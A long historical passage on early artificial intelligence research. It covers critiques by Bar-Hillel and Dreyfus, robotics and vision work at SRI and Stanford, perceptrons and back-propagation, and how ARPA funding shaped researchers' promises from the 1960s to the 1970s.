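The usual way to resolve an ambiguous word at the time was to look at the words around it. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning by checking enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words are nearby will give "pen" the same meaning in both.

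His colleagues then asked why they could not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this idea of a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them instead of storing them. He accepted that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make the right ones in the right circumstances.

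Dreyfus illustrated the same problem with a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the result depends on something unusual, such as the horse having an allergy or the jockey having quarreled with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, and one that checks only a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.

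Bar-Hillel also explained why the work had looked nearly finished. If each word has two translations on average, a twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. Reducing these to about eighty looks like most of the job, but it still leaves four words with three possible translations each, and those are the hard ones. He thought the methods of 1960 left five or six such words in an average scientific sentence. The Harvard linguist Anthony Oettinger, who had produced an early mechanical dictionary, agreed with the main lines of this criticism in his own review of machine translation (Oettinger 1963). By then American agencies had begun to lose patience, and the ALPAC committee used similar arguments in 1966.

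Researchers spent decades trying to write the missing knowledge down as rules, but the expert systems of the 1980s still had very little of it outside their special subjects. The method that eventually worked was to let programs learn from large amounts of text. Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM how Fred Jelinek's group at IBM built a speech recogniser from the probabilities that one English word will follow another. By 1984 the recogniser could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

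The language models of the 2020s translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, and most of them can explain why. They learned by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, and a model can predict what people write about boxes and pens more easily if it has learned something about their sizes. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could use it. Weaver was closer to the truth than he seemed in 1960, although a program has to learn from far more text than the article or book it is translating.

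### Vision and movement

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record how bright each point is. If the light changes or the camera moves, nearly all the numbers change, even though the objects are the same. People recognise a chair from any side without effort, so recognising objects naturally seemed like one of the easier parts of intelligence.

The engineers at SRI gave their robot Shakey a simple environment to see, a few rooms with flat walls and large, plain blocks. Shakey had a television camera, a range finder and bump detectors, and it communicated by radio with a computer in another room. The program used the sensor signals to build a model of the rooms, planned a series of actions in that model, and then tried to carry them out. On a good day, Shakey could push a block to a chosen place in a few hours. The program could not have built its model in an ordinary office, with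 papers on the desks and people walking about.

The Stanford Cart was a small platform on bicycle wheels with a television camera. Engineers at Stanford had built it in the early 1960s to study how people on Earth could steer a vehicle on the Moon despite the delay in radio signals, and McCarthy's laboratory later took it over. In the 1970s Moravec wrote programs to let it drive itself. At each stop the camera took nine pictures as it slid along a rail. The computer picked out distinctive points, compared the pictures to work out how far away each point was, and planned a path around the obstacles. The Cart then rolled forward about a metre, stopped, and repeated the process.

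In 1979 the Stanford Cart crossed a room full of chairs without human help. It covered about 20 metres in around five hours, taking ten to fifteen minutes for each metre. The small lizard that I. J. Good had proposed as a first goal in 1962 would have crossed the room in seconds. The Cart did worse outdoors, partly because the shadows moved with the sun between one set of pictures and the next.

Work on machines that read print ran into the same trouble. Dreyfus found a promise from August 1957 that in about two years a machine would be able to read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel, who collected such failed promises, reported that the best estimates he knew put a reliable and versatile reader five years away. In 1963 Oettinger expected machines in the foreseeable future to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typewritten pages. According to Haigh, banks got commercial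 machines in 1996 that could read handwritten numbers on cheques.

### Learning

Knowledge and vision would have been much easier to deal with if machines could have learned for themselves. Some already learned a little. Samuel's draughts program adjusted the weight it gave to different features of a position, but Samuel had supplied most of the features. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser surveyed pattern-recognition programs and wrote that the programmer's ingenuity would limit them all until machines could find their own features. A program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler soon made a start on this, as Dreyfus acknowledged.

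The perceptron was a more radical attempt. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed a machine with a camera of 400 pixels, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. During training it strengthened or weakened the weights until its answers matched the examples. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of what such machines could and could not do.

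Their point is easiest to see in a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. If the total is greater than a threshold t, its output is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Suppose we want the unit to compute "exclusive-or", which means that the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. Four things then have to be true:

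- With both inputs 0, the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only x₁ equal to 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ > t.
- With only x₂ equal to 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ > t.
- With both inputs 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding w₁ > t to w₂ > t gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t. But the last condition requires w₁ + w₂ to be no greater than t, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions, however long the training lasts.

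An extra layer of units solves the problem. One unit in this layer can detect whether at least one input is 1, and another whether both are. The output unit then subtracts the second answer from the first. Researchers knew in the 1960s that networks with more layers could do more, but they had no good way to train them. When a network with several layers gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which of the inner weights to change. Because each unit is either on or off, a small change to an inner weight usually leaves the output the same, so the output doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction.

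Back-propagation solved this. It replaces the on-off threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight changes the output slightly. The program then works backwards from the error, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts them all a little. Seppo Linnainmaa in Finland published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos at Harvard described its use for networks in 1974. Few AI researchers noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated it in *Nature* in 1986.

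Minsky and Papert often get the blame for the delay, and their book probably did discourage people. Haigh writes that Minsky helped to dismantle Rosenblatt's legacy, and that by the 1980s neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks. But back-propagation also needs a great deal of computing and many examples, so a research group that had discovered it in 1963 could have trained only tiny networks. Even after 1986, neural networks remained a minority interest for another quarter of a century.

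### Computing power

The PDP-6 computer that the Stanford laboratory received in 1966 carried out about 250,000 instructions a second, and many people shared it. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated how this compared with a brain. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood fairly well what it does. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Moravec knew from his own vision programs that each detection takes a computer about 100 instructions, so a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match a retina. He assumed that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much, or 10 trillion instructions a second.

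By this estimate the PDP-6 was 40 million times too slow to match a brain, and 4,000 times too slow to match a retina. The estimate is very rough. Moravec had to assume that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and a decade later he raised his figure to 100 trillion. Other estimates vary by several powers of ten. But even if he overestimated the brain's speed by a factor of 1,000, the PDP-6 was still far too slow.

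Current computers far exceed Moravec's figures. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can do nearly 1,000 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, and data centres run many thousands of such chips together. These operations differ from the PDP-6's instructions, so the comparison is approximate.

Training takes even more computing than running a finished system. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. At one operation per instruction, the PDP-6 would have needed more than two trillion years to do the same training.

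### Dreyfus: the approach was wrong

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had misunderstood how people think. His best evidence came from chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon had found that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before making a move. In one of their transcripts, a player notices that a rook is undefended before starting to calculate. Dreyfus argued that the player noticed the rook by taking in the board as a whole, much as people notice a clock when it stops ticking, and could not have found it by checking every piece in turn.

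Hubert Dreyfus thought that people had three abilities that programs lacked. They could use cues at the edge of their attention, which he called fringe consciousness. They could also tell what was essential to a problem from what was incidental, and leave a word or situation ambiguous until they needed to be more precise. He therefore expected further progress in simple formal tasks, such as logic and easy games, but little in difficult games like chess and none in ordinary language or the recognition of distorted patterns. He compared the researchers to alchemists, and to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the Moon.

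AI researchers mostly ignored Hubert Dreyfus or made fun of him. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of "a budget of fallacies" and picked out his claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right about ping-pong, since an engineer at Bell Laboratories had built a robot that played it by the late 1980s. Dreyfus had also written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to MIT's chess program, Mac Hack.

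Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read Dreyfus's original text, but he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. That seems fair, since heuristic search and hand-written rules never led to good translation or reliable vision, and very different methods eventually did. Shannon, one of the few AI pioneers Dreyfus quoted with approval, suspected in 1961 that such tasks might need a computer in which no single component had a simple, easily described job, a description that fits large neural networks well.

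But Dreyfus also made the stronger claim that digital computers could never do these things, and he was wrong. Neural networks run on digital computers, and by 2026 they could translate, solve riddles and recognise distorted pictures, and they played chess and Go better than any human. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" loosely, to mean a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Some passages are hard to read that way, such as the one where Dreyfus wrote that researchers would need "non-digital automata" in the long run.

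They also show where his argument failed. He thought a computer would get stuck on language because it would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle the meaning of any. Today's language models start with a rough set of numbers for each word and adjust all of them together, layer by layer, so that the words and their context become more definite at the same time. In chess, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself, examined about 80,000 positions a second. The best conventional program examined tens of millions, but AlphaZero beat it because its network was good at picking out the moves worth examining. Dreyfus had described this skill well but wrongly thought that only people could have it.

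### McCarthy: basic ideas were missing

McCarthy agreed that the field was in poor shape but thought the right kind of research would fix it. In his reply to Lighthill, he complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone programs a computer to do something new, announces that it worked, and never explains which mechanisms made it work. He was also tired of general schemes like the General Problem Solver, whose inventors believed that any knowledge would fit into them and published predictions on that basis.

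McCarthy thought the main gap was in representing knowledge. Nobody knew how to put ordinary facts about objects, actions and their effects into a form that a program could use for many purposes. He wrote that most AI researchers wanted more progress on this problem before expecting much from programs that acquire knowledge by themselves.

McCarthy's general diagnosis has held up well. The methods that worked by 2026 depended on ideas that nobody had in usable form in 1963, including back-propagation and the transformer, a network design Google researchers published in 2017. But contrary to what he expected, representation came from learning. Researchers never found a general way to write common sense down. They let networks learn from examples, and the networks developed their own representations, which people still find hard to read. McCarthy also expected that one of the general schemes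 would eventually prove adequate. He may have been right about that too, since a single type of network now handles text, pictures and sound.

Chess was a smaller disappointment for McCarthy. He expected master-level play to require programs that recognised patterns and "chess ideas", and he lost a £250 bet that a computer would play much better than an experienced amateur by 1978. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second, with comparatively little of the understanding that McCarthy had hoped to learn about.

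### Moravec: the machines were far too slow

Moravec's Cart took a quarter of an hour to travel each metre, and he blamed the computers. From 1976 onwards he argued that researchers had underestimated how much computing the brain does, above all in seeing and moving, and that machines would reach human level when their hardware could do as much. Hardly anybody else was making forecasts at this time. Muehlhauser's collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two are Moravec's, and all three extrapolate from the growth of computing power.

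The history of neural networks largely supports Moravec. Back-propagation was well known from 1986, but it became the main method in AI only after 2012, when researchers in Toronto trained a network on graphics chips and won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Much of the progress since then has come from training larger networks on more data. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a supercomputer to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and one did in 2002.

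Faster computers alone would not have been enough. A modern computer running the General Problem Solver would solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle instantly but still could not translate Bar-Hillel's sentence. Extra speed gives limited help to a program that searches exhaustively, as the chess figures show, whereas a network that learns can make good use of each increase. Hardware passed Moravec's estimate long ago, but robots remain clumsier than his argument would suggest. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, yet no robot can tidy an unfamiliar house as well as a person.

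None of the three put much emphasis on data. In the 1970s, before the web, the best source of English text IBM's speech group could find was a set of legal documents, about 100 million words, that the company had digitized while defending itself in an antitrust case. Language models now train on more than 10,000 times as much text, hardly any of which existed in machine-readable form in 1963.

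## How ARPA's money shaped what researchers promised, 1962 to 1976

ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for most American AI research, so researchers made many of their predictions in proposals for new or continued funding. These proposals are better evidence than speeches or magazine interviews, because the same people usually had to account for what they had done in another proposal a year or two later.

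### How Licklider chose whom to pay

J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, IPTO, funded researchers he trusted rather than particular projects. He gave them enough money to build up a laboratory and left most of the decisions to them. He held no competition for the grants and did not ask for specific results by set dates.

McCarthy found this very comfortable. He told Aspray that he went to Washington as rarely as possible and preferred to get his money "by mail order". ARPA never gave him everything he asked for, but nobody there told him what to leave out. Other government offices administered the contracts. McCarthy's favorite was a supply office in Washington that he supposed normally bought things like pencils, and its staff never asked him a question. When officials occasionally complained that they had received no reports, the laboratory sent some, but McCarthy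 saw no evidence that anyone read them.

Licklider could also be forceful. McCarthy had heard that Licklider "virtually forced" a large time-sharing project on MIT, though Robert Fano, who directed it, remembered a more equal arrangement. At Carnegie, ARPA supported computer science as a whole and did not separate AI from the rest. The National Research Council quotes Allen Newell recalling in 1984 that nothing like this support had been "in our wildest imaginings".

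ARPA had good reasons to fund research this way. Hardly anyone outside the field could have judged a proposal about machine intelligence in 1963, and researchers who had promised nothing specific could drop an idea that wasn't working. Concentrating the money also made sense because computers were expensive. McCarthy calculated that the large machine he wanted cost about as much as employing one person for thirty years, so if ARPA had divided its money among twenty universities, none could have bought one.

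The main disadvantage was that researchers unknown to ARPA's officials had little chance of getting funded. McCarthy named the University of Texas as an early centre of AI that, as far as he knew, never got ARPA money. The method also gave ARPA no way to tell whether a laboratory was doing well, other than asking the people who ran it.

ARPA's funding gave researchers little reason to exaggerate at first. They were more tempted when their laboratory had dozens of employees and its contract was about to run out.

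### What Stanford asked for in 1969

By the end of the 1960s the Stanford project had grown from six people to several dozen. *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969) asked ARPA for $1,975,859, roughly $17 million in today's money, to cover eighteen months from January 1970. About $300,000 was for a separate group under Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, which was writing a program for chemists.

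Salaries ($848,863) and the university's overhead charge ($483,851) made up two-thirds of the request. The salaries included those of twenty student research assistants on the main project. Another $80,000 was for display terminals, because people were already using the existing six about eighteen hours a day. Very little of this was optional, and McCarthy would have had to dismiss most of his staff if ARPA had refused.

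### Moravec's account of the exaggeration

Hans Moravec thought that this dependence had led researchers into "a web of increasing exaggeration". In the account he gave Daniel Crevier, published in Crevier's 1993 history of AI, the researchers' first promises to ARPA were much too optimistic, and they delivered much less. When they applied again, they felt that they could not promise less than before, so they promised more. Eventually some officials lost patience. Moravec had heard that these officials talked of teaching certain laboratories a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

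A laboratory could plausibly promise more after falling short, without anyone lying. Suppose it promises a robot that can assemble a radio and two years later has one that can stack blocks. If it asks for money to finish the original robot, the sponsor will notice that he is paying for the same thing twice. It is easier to propose a more ambitious robot and describe the block-stacking one as a first step towards it.

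If Moravec was right, each proposal should promise more than the one before, even though the researchers had fallen short of their earlier promises. Two pairs of proposals from the period, one from Stanford and one from MIT, provide a test.

### Stanford, 1969 and 1971

In 1969, McCarthy and colleagues at Stanford told ARPA frankly that nobody could say how long it would take to duplicate human intellectual performance, because some of the fundamental discoveries were still to come. They called a full solution "unpredictably far off". They also admitted that their work on vision and robots had gone more slowly than they first expected. They blamed the difficulty of getting a suitable time-shared computer and the shortage of good computer scientists mainly interested in vision.

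They were more optimistic about particular projects. *Project Technical Report* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1971) was largely the text of their next proposal, so readers can compare the two.

| What they expected in 1969 | What they reported in March 1971 |
|---|---|
| By 1971, a robot arm that uses a camera to correct its movements, picks a given object out of a complicated scene, and builds castles from blocks | The arm and camera had solved a puzzle with coloured cubes. Using the camera to control stacking was still a plan |
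| Within five years, a car that drives itself, unreliably, from the laboratory to the freeway | The vehicle no longer had its own section. The cart was on the equipment list |
| In five to ten years, one computer serving several terminals that people talk to | The group had cut back its speech work because Raj Reddy, who led it, had left |
| A chemistry program that handles more kinds of molecule and more kinds of data | It handled some molecules with rings and used magnetic resonance data |

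The chemistry group did roughly what it had said it would, but the robot group fell short, most strikingly on automatic driving. In 1969 the cart could follow a white line in good light, and McCarthy and his colleagues believed that by 1974 a car could cope with traffic, pedestrians, animals and signals, though not reliably. In 1979 Moravec's cart needed five hours to cross a room.

The first half of Moravec's account fits Stanford well, but the second half does not. McCarthy and his colleagues promised less each time they fell short. In the 1960s McCarthy expected his robot to wire and solder a Heathkit within a couple of years. In 1969 he and his colleagues hoped it would build castles. In 1971 they wrote that they wanted a machine that could see and handle things in simple industrial situations, but that this was beyond their present abilities and they expected "modest gains" in the next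 two years. They planned first to stack blocks and put a square pin through a square hole, and to try screwing a bolt into a nut once the vision programs were better.

They did not ask for more money either. The 1969 request came to $1,362,332 for the year to June 1971 and $1,350,000 for each of the following two years, while prices were rising by about 5% a year. To keep within this total, the chemistry group cut its budget for computer time from about $6,000 a month to $4,000.

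In 1971 McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a small new project in machine translation, which most government sponsors had abandoned after the ALPAC report of 1966. The project was less of an escalation than it may seem, because its first programs would translate into English and French only from an artificial language without ambiguities. This avoided the problem of ambiguity, which had defeated earlier translators.

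The Stanford group that did promise more was the successful one. Feigenbaum and Lederberg's program, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of organic molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into pieces and sorts the pieces by mass. By 1969 it was at least as good as professional analysts for a few families of molecules. In April 1970 the group applied to the National Institutes of Health for money to turn DENDRAL into a practical tool. In 1971 it sought money from ARPA for Meta-DENDRAL, a program that would discover the rules of mass spectrometry by itself instead of getting them from chemists. The group also wrote that computers would "almost certainly" write most computer programs within two or three decades, or between 1991 and 2001, which was a generation too early.

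Meta-DENDRAL worked, rediscovering known rules and proposing new ones, according to the National Research Council. Making a bigger promise after a success is normal in science and differs from the exaggeration that Moravec described.

### MIT, 1970 and 1973

MIT fits his account better. In a 1970 proposal to ARPA, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote that its Artificial Intelligence Project wanted a vision system that could make sense of a desk littered with books, pens and telephones, or guide an assembly line. They gave no dates, and they admitted that existing systems worked well only on very simple objects with few shadows or reflections. They also wrote that current programs hardly approached the competence of a small child when a problem required some understanding of space, time or what people want.

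Minsky and Papert were just as careful about their best result, a program by the student Terry Winograd that later became famous as SHRDLU. The program carried out typed English instructions about a simulated table of coloured blocks and answered questions about what it had done and why. They printed a long sample conversation and warned twice that it was misleading. The sample used most of the words the program knew, and the program would do worse if the user changed the subject.

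Three years later the vision system still handled only blocks, wedges, pyramids and similar objects with flat, uniform surfaces. But in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) promised much more. They listed milestones and wrote that they would be surprised if any took as much as three years. They were "firmly committed" to one milestone and sure that it was already within the state of the art. In it, someone would tell a robot in ordinary English that a circuit board probably had a defective diode, perhaps the third in the row on the left, and ask the robot to check it and replace it if necessary.

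The task was deliberately hard. The robot would get no diagram or other description of the board, and nobody could mark the board to help the camera. The person giving the order could use any wording that a "not particularly smart" human technician would understand. The robot would have to see small, shiny, curved parts, handle them delicately, and treat "I think" and "probably" as signs that the speaker might be wrong. Other milestones included a robot that made a cup of instant coffee and a version of SHRDLU that people could extend by explaining new things to it in English.

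Minsky and Papert expected some readers to worry about how many problems remained. They answered that intelligence had many subsystems, but fewer than an Apollo mission to the Moon, and that MIT had already considered a significant fraction of them. This was a guess, because nobody had a list of what intelligence needed like the one NASA had for a Moon rocket. Robots still could not do the diode task under these conditions decades after the three years were up.

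Between 1970 and 1973 the MIT group went from a vague aim with no date to a difficult demonstration with a deadline, although its vision system still could not recognize a telephone. Moravec described this change but may have been wrong about its cause. Minsky and Papert wrote that their earlier proposals had not given a very clear picture of the actual projects or their practical consequences, and that they wanted to be more concrete this time. By 1973 ARPA was asking all its researchers for concrete results. Researchers who have to name a goal and a date will often get the date wrong, even if they are no more optimistic than before.

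Two pairs of proposals are too few to settle the matter, and the first promises, from 1962 and 1963, which Moravec thought were the most important, are missing. But the Stanford pair does show that a laboratory could admit disappointing results, promise less, and survive, since McCarthy's was still running at the end of the decade. According to the National Research Council, ARPA's funding for Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much in these years, so if officials did threaten to cut the big contracts to almost nothing, they generally did not carry out the threat.

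### The tightening after 1969

ARPA became more demanding in several steps. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over IPTO and turned its support for AI into a formal programme with its own budget line and subdivisions. This made the spending easier to see, so Roberts had to justify it to the Defense Department and Congress, and he asked researchers for interim reports and more tangible results.

The Mansfield Amendment, named after Mike Mansfield, the leader of the Democrats in the Senate, became law in November 1969, at a time when many people were angry about the Vietnam War and the amount of university science that the military paid for. It was section 203 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1970, though some histories date it to 1973. It prohibited the defence department from using money from that act for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military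 function or operation".

The strict rule lasted only a year. In October 1970 Congress replaced it with a much weaker one, which required only that the Secretary of Defense judge the research to have a "potential relationship" to a military function. Almost any work on computers could pass that test. The later date may come from confusion with the events of 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared in Britain and DARPA was reconsidering its own AI research.

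But officials went on behaving as if the strict rule still applied. McCarthy told Aspray that from about 1970 ARPA became "increasingly short range" and wanted to know what he would do for it in the next two years. ARPA also announced that it was abolishing robotics. As McCarthy remembered the argument, robots were for factories and ARPA wanted "things that go bang". Fano noticed that IPTO had considered training graduate students one of its main purposes in the 1960s, but by the mid-1970s it paid for particular pieces of research, and any training was incidental.

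These changes affected some laboratories much more than others. McCarthy said that Stanford never dropped robotics. When ARPA removed something from a proposal and cut the funding, he used the remaining money to do roughly what he had intended. He thought ARPA's official doctrines had changed far more than the research it supported. SRI, which had built the robot Shakey and relied heavily on robotics, had a much harder time. McCarthy considered Shakey a good start that ARPA had "clobbered".

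The strictest manager was George Heilmeier, an engineer from the electronics company RCA who had helped invent the liquid crystal display. He became director of DARPA in 1975 and expected every proposal to answer a short list of questions, which DARPA still uses. What are you trying to do, in plain language? How do people do it today, and what is new in your approach? Who will care if you succeed? What will it cost, how long will it take, and how will we test whether it is working?

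Licklider, who was running IPTO again, had the awkward job of explaining this to the researchers he had once left alone. In the spring of 1975 he wrote to them about what Heilmeier wanted from AI, which included computers that could read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in a stream of speech, and help with sonar. These goals were useful and testable, but most of the leading researchers were not working on anything like them.

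Heilmeier's questions were reasonable, and ARPA could have learned a lot by asking them in 1963, but they suit engineering better than basic research. McCarthy had written in December 1972 that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. That was an honest answer to "how long will it take?", but Heilmeier would not have given anyone a contract based on it.

### The speech programme, 1971 to 1976

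ARPA had already tried setting measurable goals in its Speech Understanding Research programme, which Roberts started in 1971 against the advice of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. He wanted a computer that could understand continuous English from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers, a quiet room and a restricted subject.

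Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for another five. The National Research Council lists the main groups as Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt Beranek and Newman. Carnegie Mellon had an advantage because Reddy had moved there from Stanford. Before he left, his Stanford program could recognise up to 560 words with 95 to 98% accuracy, but it took 2 to 15 seconds a word and mostly worked on separate words and short phrases. People do not leave gaps between words in normal speech, so a program that processes whole sentences also has to find where each word begins and ends.

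Carnegie Mellon produced two systems for the final tests in 1976. Both answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science papers, such as whether any were by a certain author.

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre wrote for his doctorate, first combined every sentence the user was allowed to say, and the usual pronunciations of each word, into a network of about 15,000 points. Each point stood for a short sound, and each path through the network was a complete sentence. When someone spoke, Harpy cut the recording into short pieces, compared each piece with the sounds that could come next, and scored each path. It kept only the paths with the best scores so that their number did not grow too large to search. At the end it chose the best complete path.

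Hearsay-II divided the work among separate programs, each of which handled one aspect of speech, such as syllables, words or grammar. They communicated through a shared area of memory called the blackboard. One program might write there that a certain stretch of sound was probably the word "papers". Another would then suggest words that could come before or after it, and a third would check those words against the sound. The system could therefore begin with the part of the sentence it had recognised most clearly and work outwards in both directions.

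Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, reviewed the results in 1977.

| | Target | Harpy | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Five | One |
| Sentences misunderstood | Fewer than 10% | 5% | 9% with a simple grammar, 26% with a richer one |
| Instructions for each second of speech | A few hundred million | 28 million | 85 million |

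By these figures Harpy easily met the targets, except perhaps the one for "many" speakers, since it was tested with five. Hearsay-II met the target for errors only with the simpler grammar. The other systems did much worse. Bolt Beranek and Newman's system understood 44% of its test sentences, and System Development Corporation's understood 24%.

Even so, DARPA ended the programme in 1976 and did not pay for the second five years. The National Research Council says that Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but that some researchers and DARPA managers believed the programme had failed. The researchers and DARPA had not agreed in detail at the start on how to test the systems, so each side could judge by its own standard.

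The grammar was the main difficulty. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but its grammar allowed only about 33 of them, on average, at each point in a sentence. The system from Bolt Beranek and Newman had to choose among nearly 200, which partly explains its poor score, so the groups' results were not directly comparable. The targets of 1971 had allowed a "highly artificial" grammar, and Lowerre was entitled to use one. But a user who phrased a sensible question in a way that was not in the network would get a wrong answer.

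Harpy was also too slow for giving a machine orders by voice. It took about four minutes to process a three-second question. The targets assumed a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions a second, but Carnegie Mellon's could carry out fewer than half a million.

According to the National Research Council's account, DARPA's speech programme ran its full five years, with a budget of $3 million a year for all the groups together. DARPA then refused to renew it, and the researchers lost the five more years of work they had expected. In a common but conflicting version of the story, DARPA had expected a system that pilots could talk to, felt that Carnegie Mellon had deceived it, and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

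The researchers were right that Harpy met the advisers' written targets, but DARPA's managers were disappointed because they had wanted something more useful. This is a problem for Moravec's explanation, because the speech researchers began with a modest promise, kept it, and still lost their funding.

The speech research was useful later. Harpy had taken its network from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program by the student James Baker, who relied on probabilities instead of hand-written rules about language. Baker and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997, twenty-one years after DARPA gave up on the follow-on, the company sold a program that took dictation in continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

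### Did the military shape the research?

Historians disagree about how much ARPA influenced what researchers did. Paul Edwards argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that military aims shaped computing and AI. The armed forces wanted to watch and direct a global conflict from central control rooms, and they paid for machines to do this. In his account, researchers learned to describe their work in military terms, officers learned from researchers what computers might do, and each side gradually adjusted its goals to the other's without generals having to give scientists orders.

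Thomas Haigh thinks the influence was weaker. In his view, the leading AI researchers took money the Cold War had made available and spent it on questions that interested them.

The Stanford proposals mostly support Haigh. In 1969, McCarthy and colleagues listed industry, space, medical diagnosis and even psychotherapy as possible uses of their work, but described no military ones. They asked ARPA to pay for research on draughts and on the board game Go, which one graduate student was studying. In 1971, after the strict version of the Mansfield Amendment had taken effect and ended, the plans still included both games and no military applications. If ARPA had been steering the laboratory towards command and control, the proposals should show some sign of it.

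McCarthy's and Minsky's testimony supports the same conclusion. In later interviews Minsky remembered the early ARPA years as a kind of heaven, in which his own former students ran the office that paid him and he never had to choose between two projects because he could afford both. But both men had reasons to say this, since scientists do not like to think that a sponsor told them what to study. McCarthy was also a poor witness on the paperwork. He told Aspray that he had ignored it as much as possible, and that the laboratory's executive officer, Lester Earnest, was really in charge of preparing the proposals.

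Edwards has a better case if one looks at which subjects got money. Licklider had funded AI because he expected it to help commanders. SRI began its AI centre to build automatons that could collect information in a "hostile environment". Speech research grew quickly when Roberts wanted it and shrank when DARPA lost interest. A sponsor that provides most of a field's money can influence it a great deal by choosing what to start and stop, without interfering in daily work.

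Haigh's description fits the 1960s, when McCarthy could get a contract from a man he had worked with and then do what he thought best. By 1975 DARPA wanted to know which military problem a program would solve and when it would be ready. Researchers who wanted to keep their laboratories had a good reason to give a date, even if they didn't know when the work would be done.

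## The official reviews of 1966 and 1973, and whether the 1970s were a winter

ARPA usually learned about the progress of AI research from the researchers it funded, while other sponsors asked outsiders. In 1966 a committee of scientists told the American government that there was no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation, and in 1973 a British mathematician gave his country's research council an equally gloomy opinion of much of AI. Many histories blame these two reviews for a first AI winter in the 1970s.

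### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration of 1954

Machine translation owed much of its early support to the publicity from one demonstration. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and a computer printed them in English almost at once. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported in the New York Times that the system had only 250 words but no foreseeable limit to the number it could store. IBM planned to design a special translating computer and expected to have it ready in three to five years, when the linguists thought they could finish their part too.

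The demonstration was the idea of Léon Dostert, who had been General Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and now ran the language institute at Georgetown University in Washington. His colleague Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. Hutchins (2004) reports in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that they showed more than sixty sentences. Garvin later published 49 of them, and some accounts give that as the total.

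The program had six rules. Its dictionary listed word stems and endings separately, each with one or two English equivalents and code numbers. A rule made the computer choose an equivalent by checking the codes of a neighbouring entry. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". The computer printed "angle" if the next entry was the ending *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule reversed the order of two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general".

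This worked because Dostert's team had chosen the sentences, which included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. The program looked only at adjacent entries. Hutchins thinks the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns with a larger dictionary. But the sentences that most impressed the journalists, about law, politics and military affairs, needed dictionary entries written specially for them.

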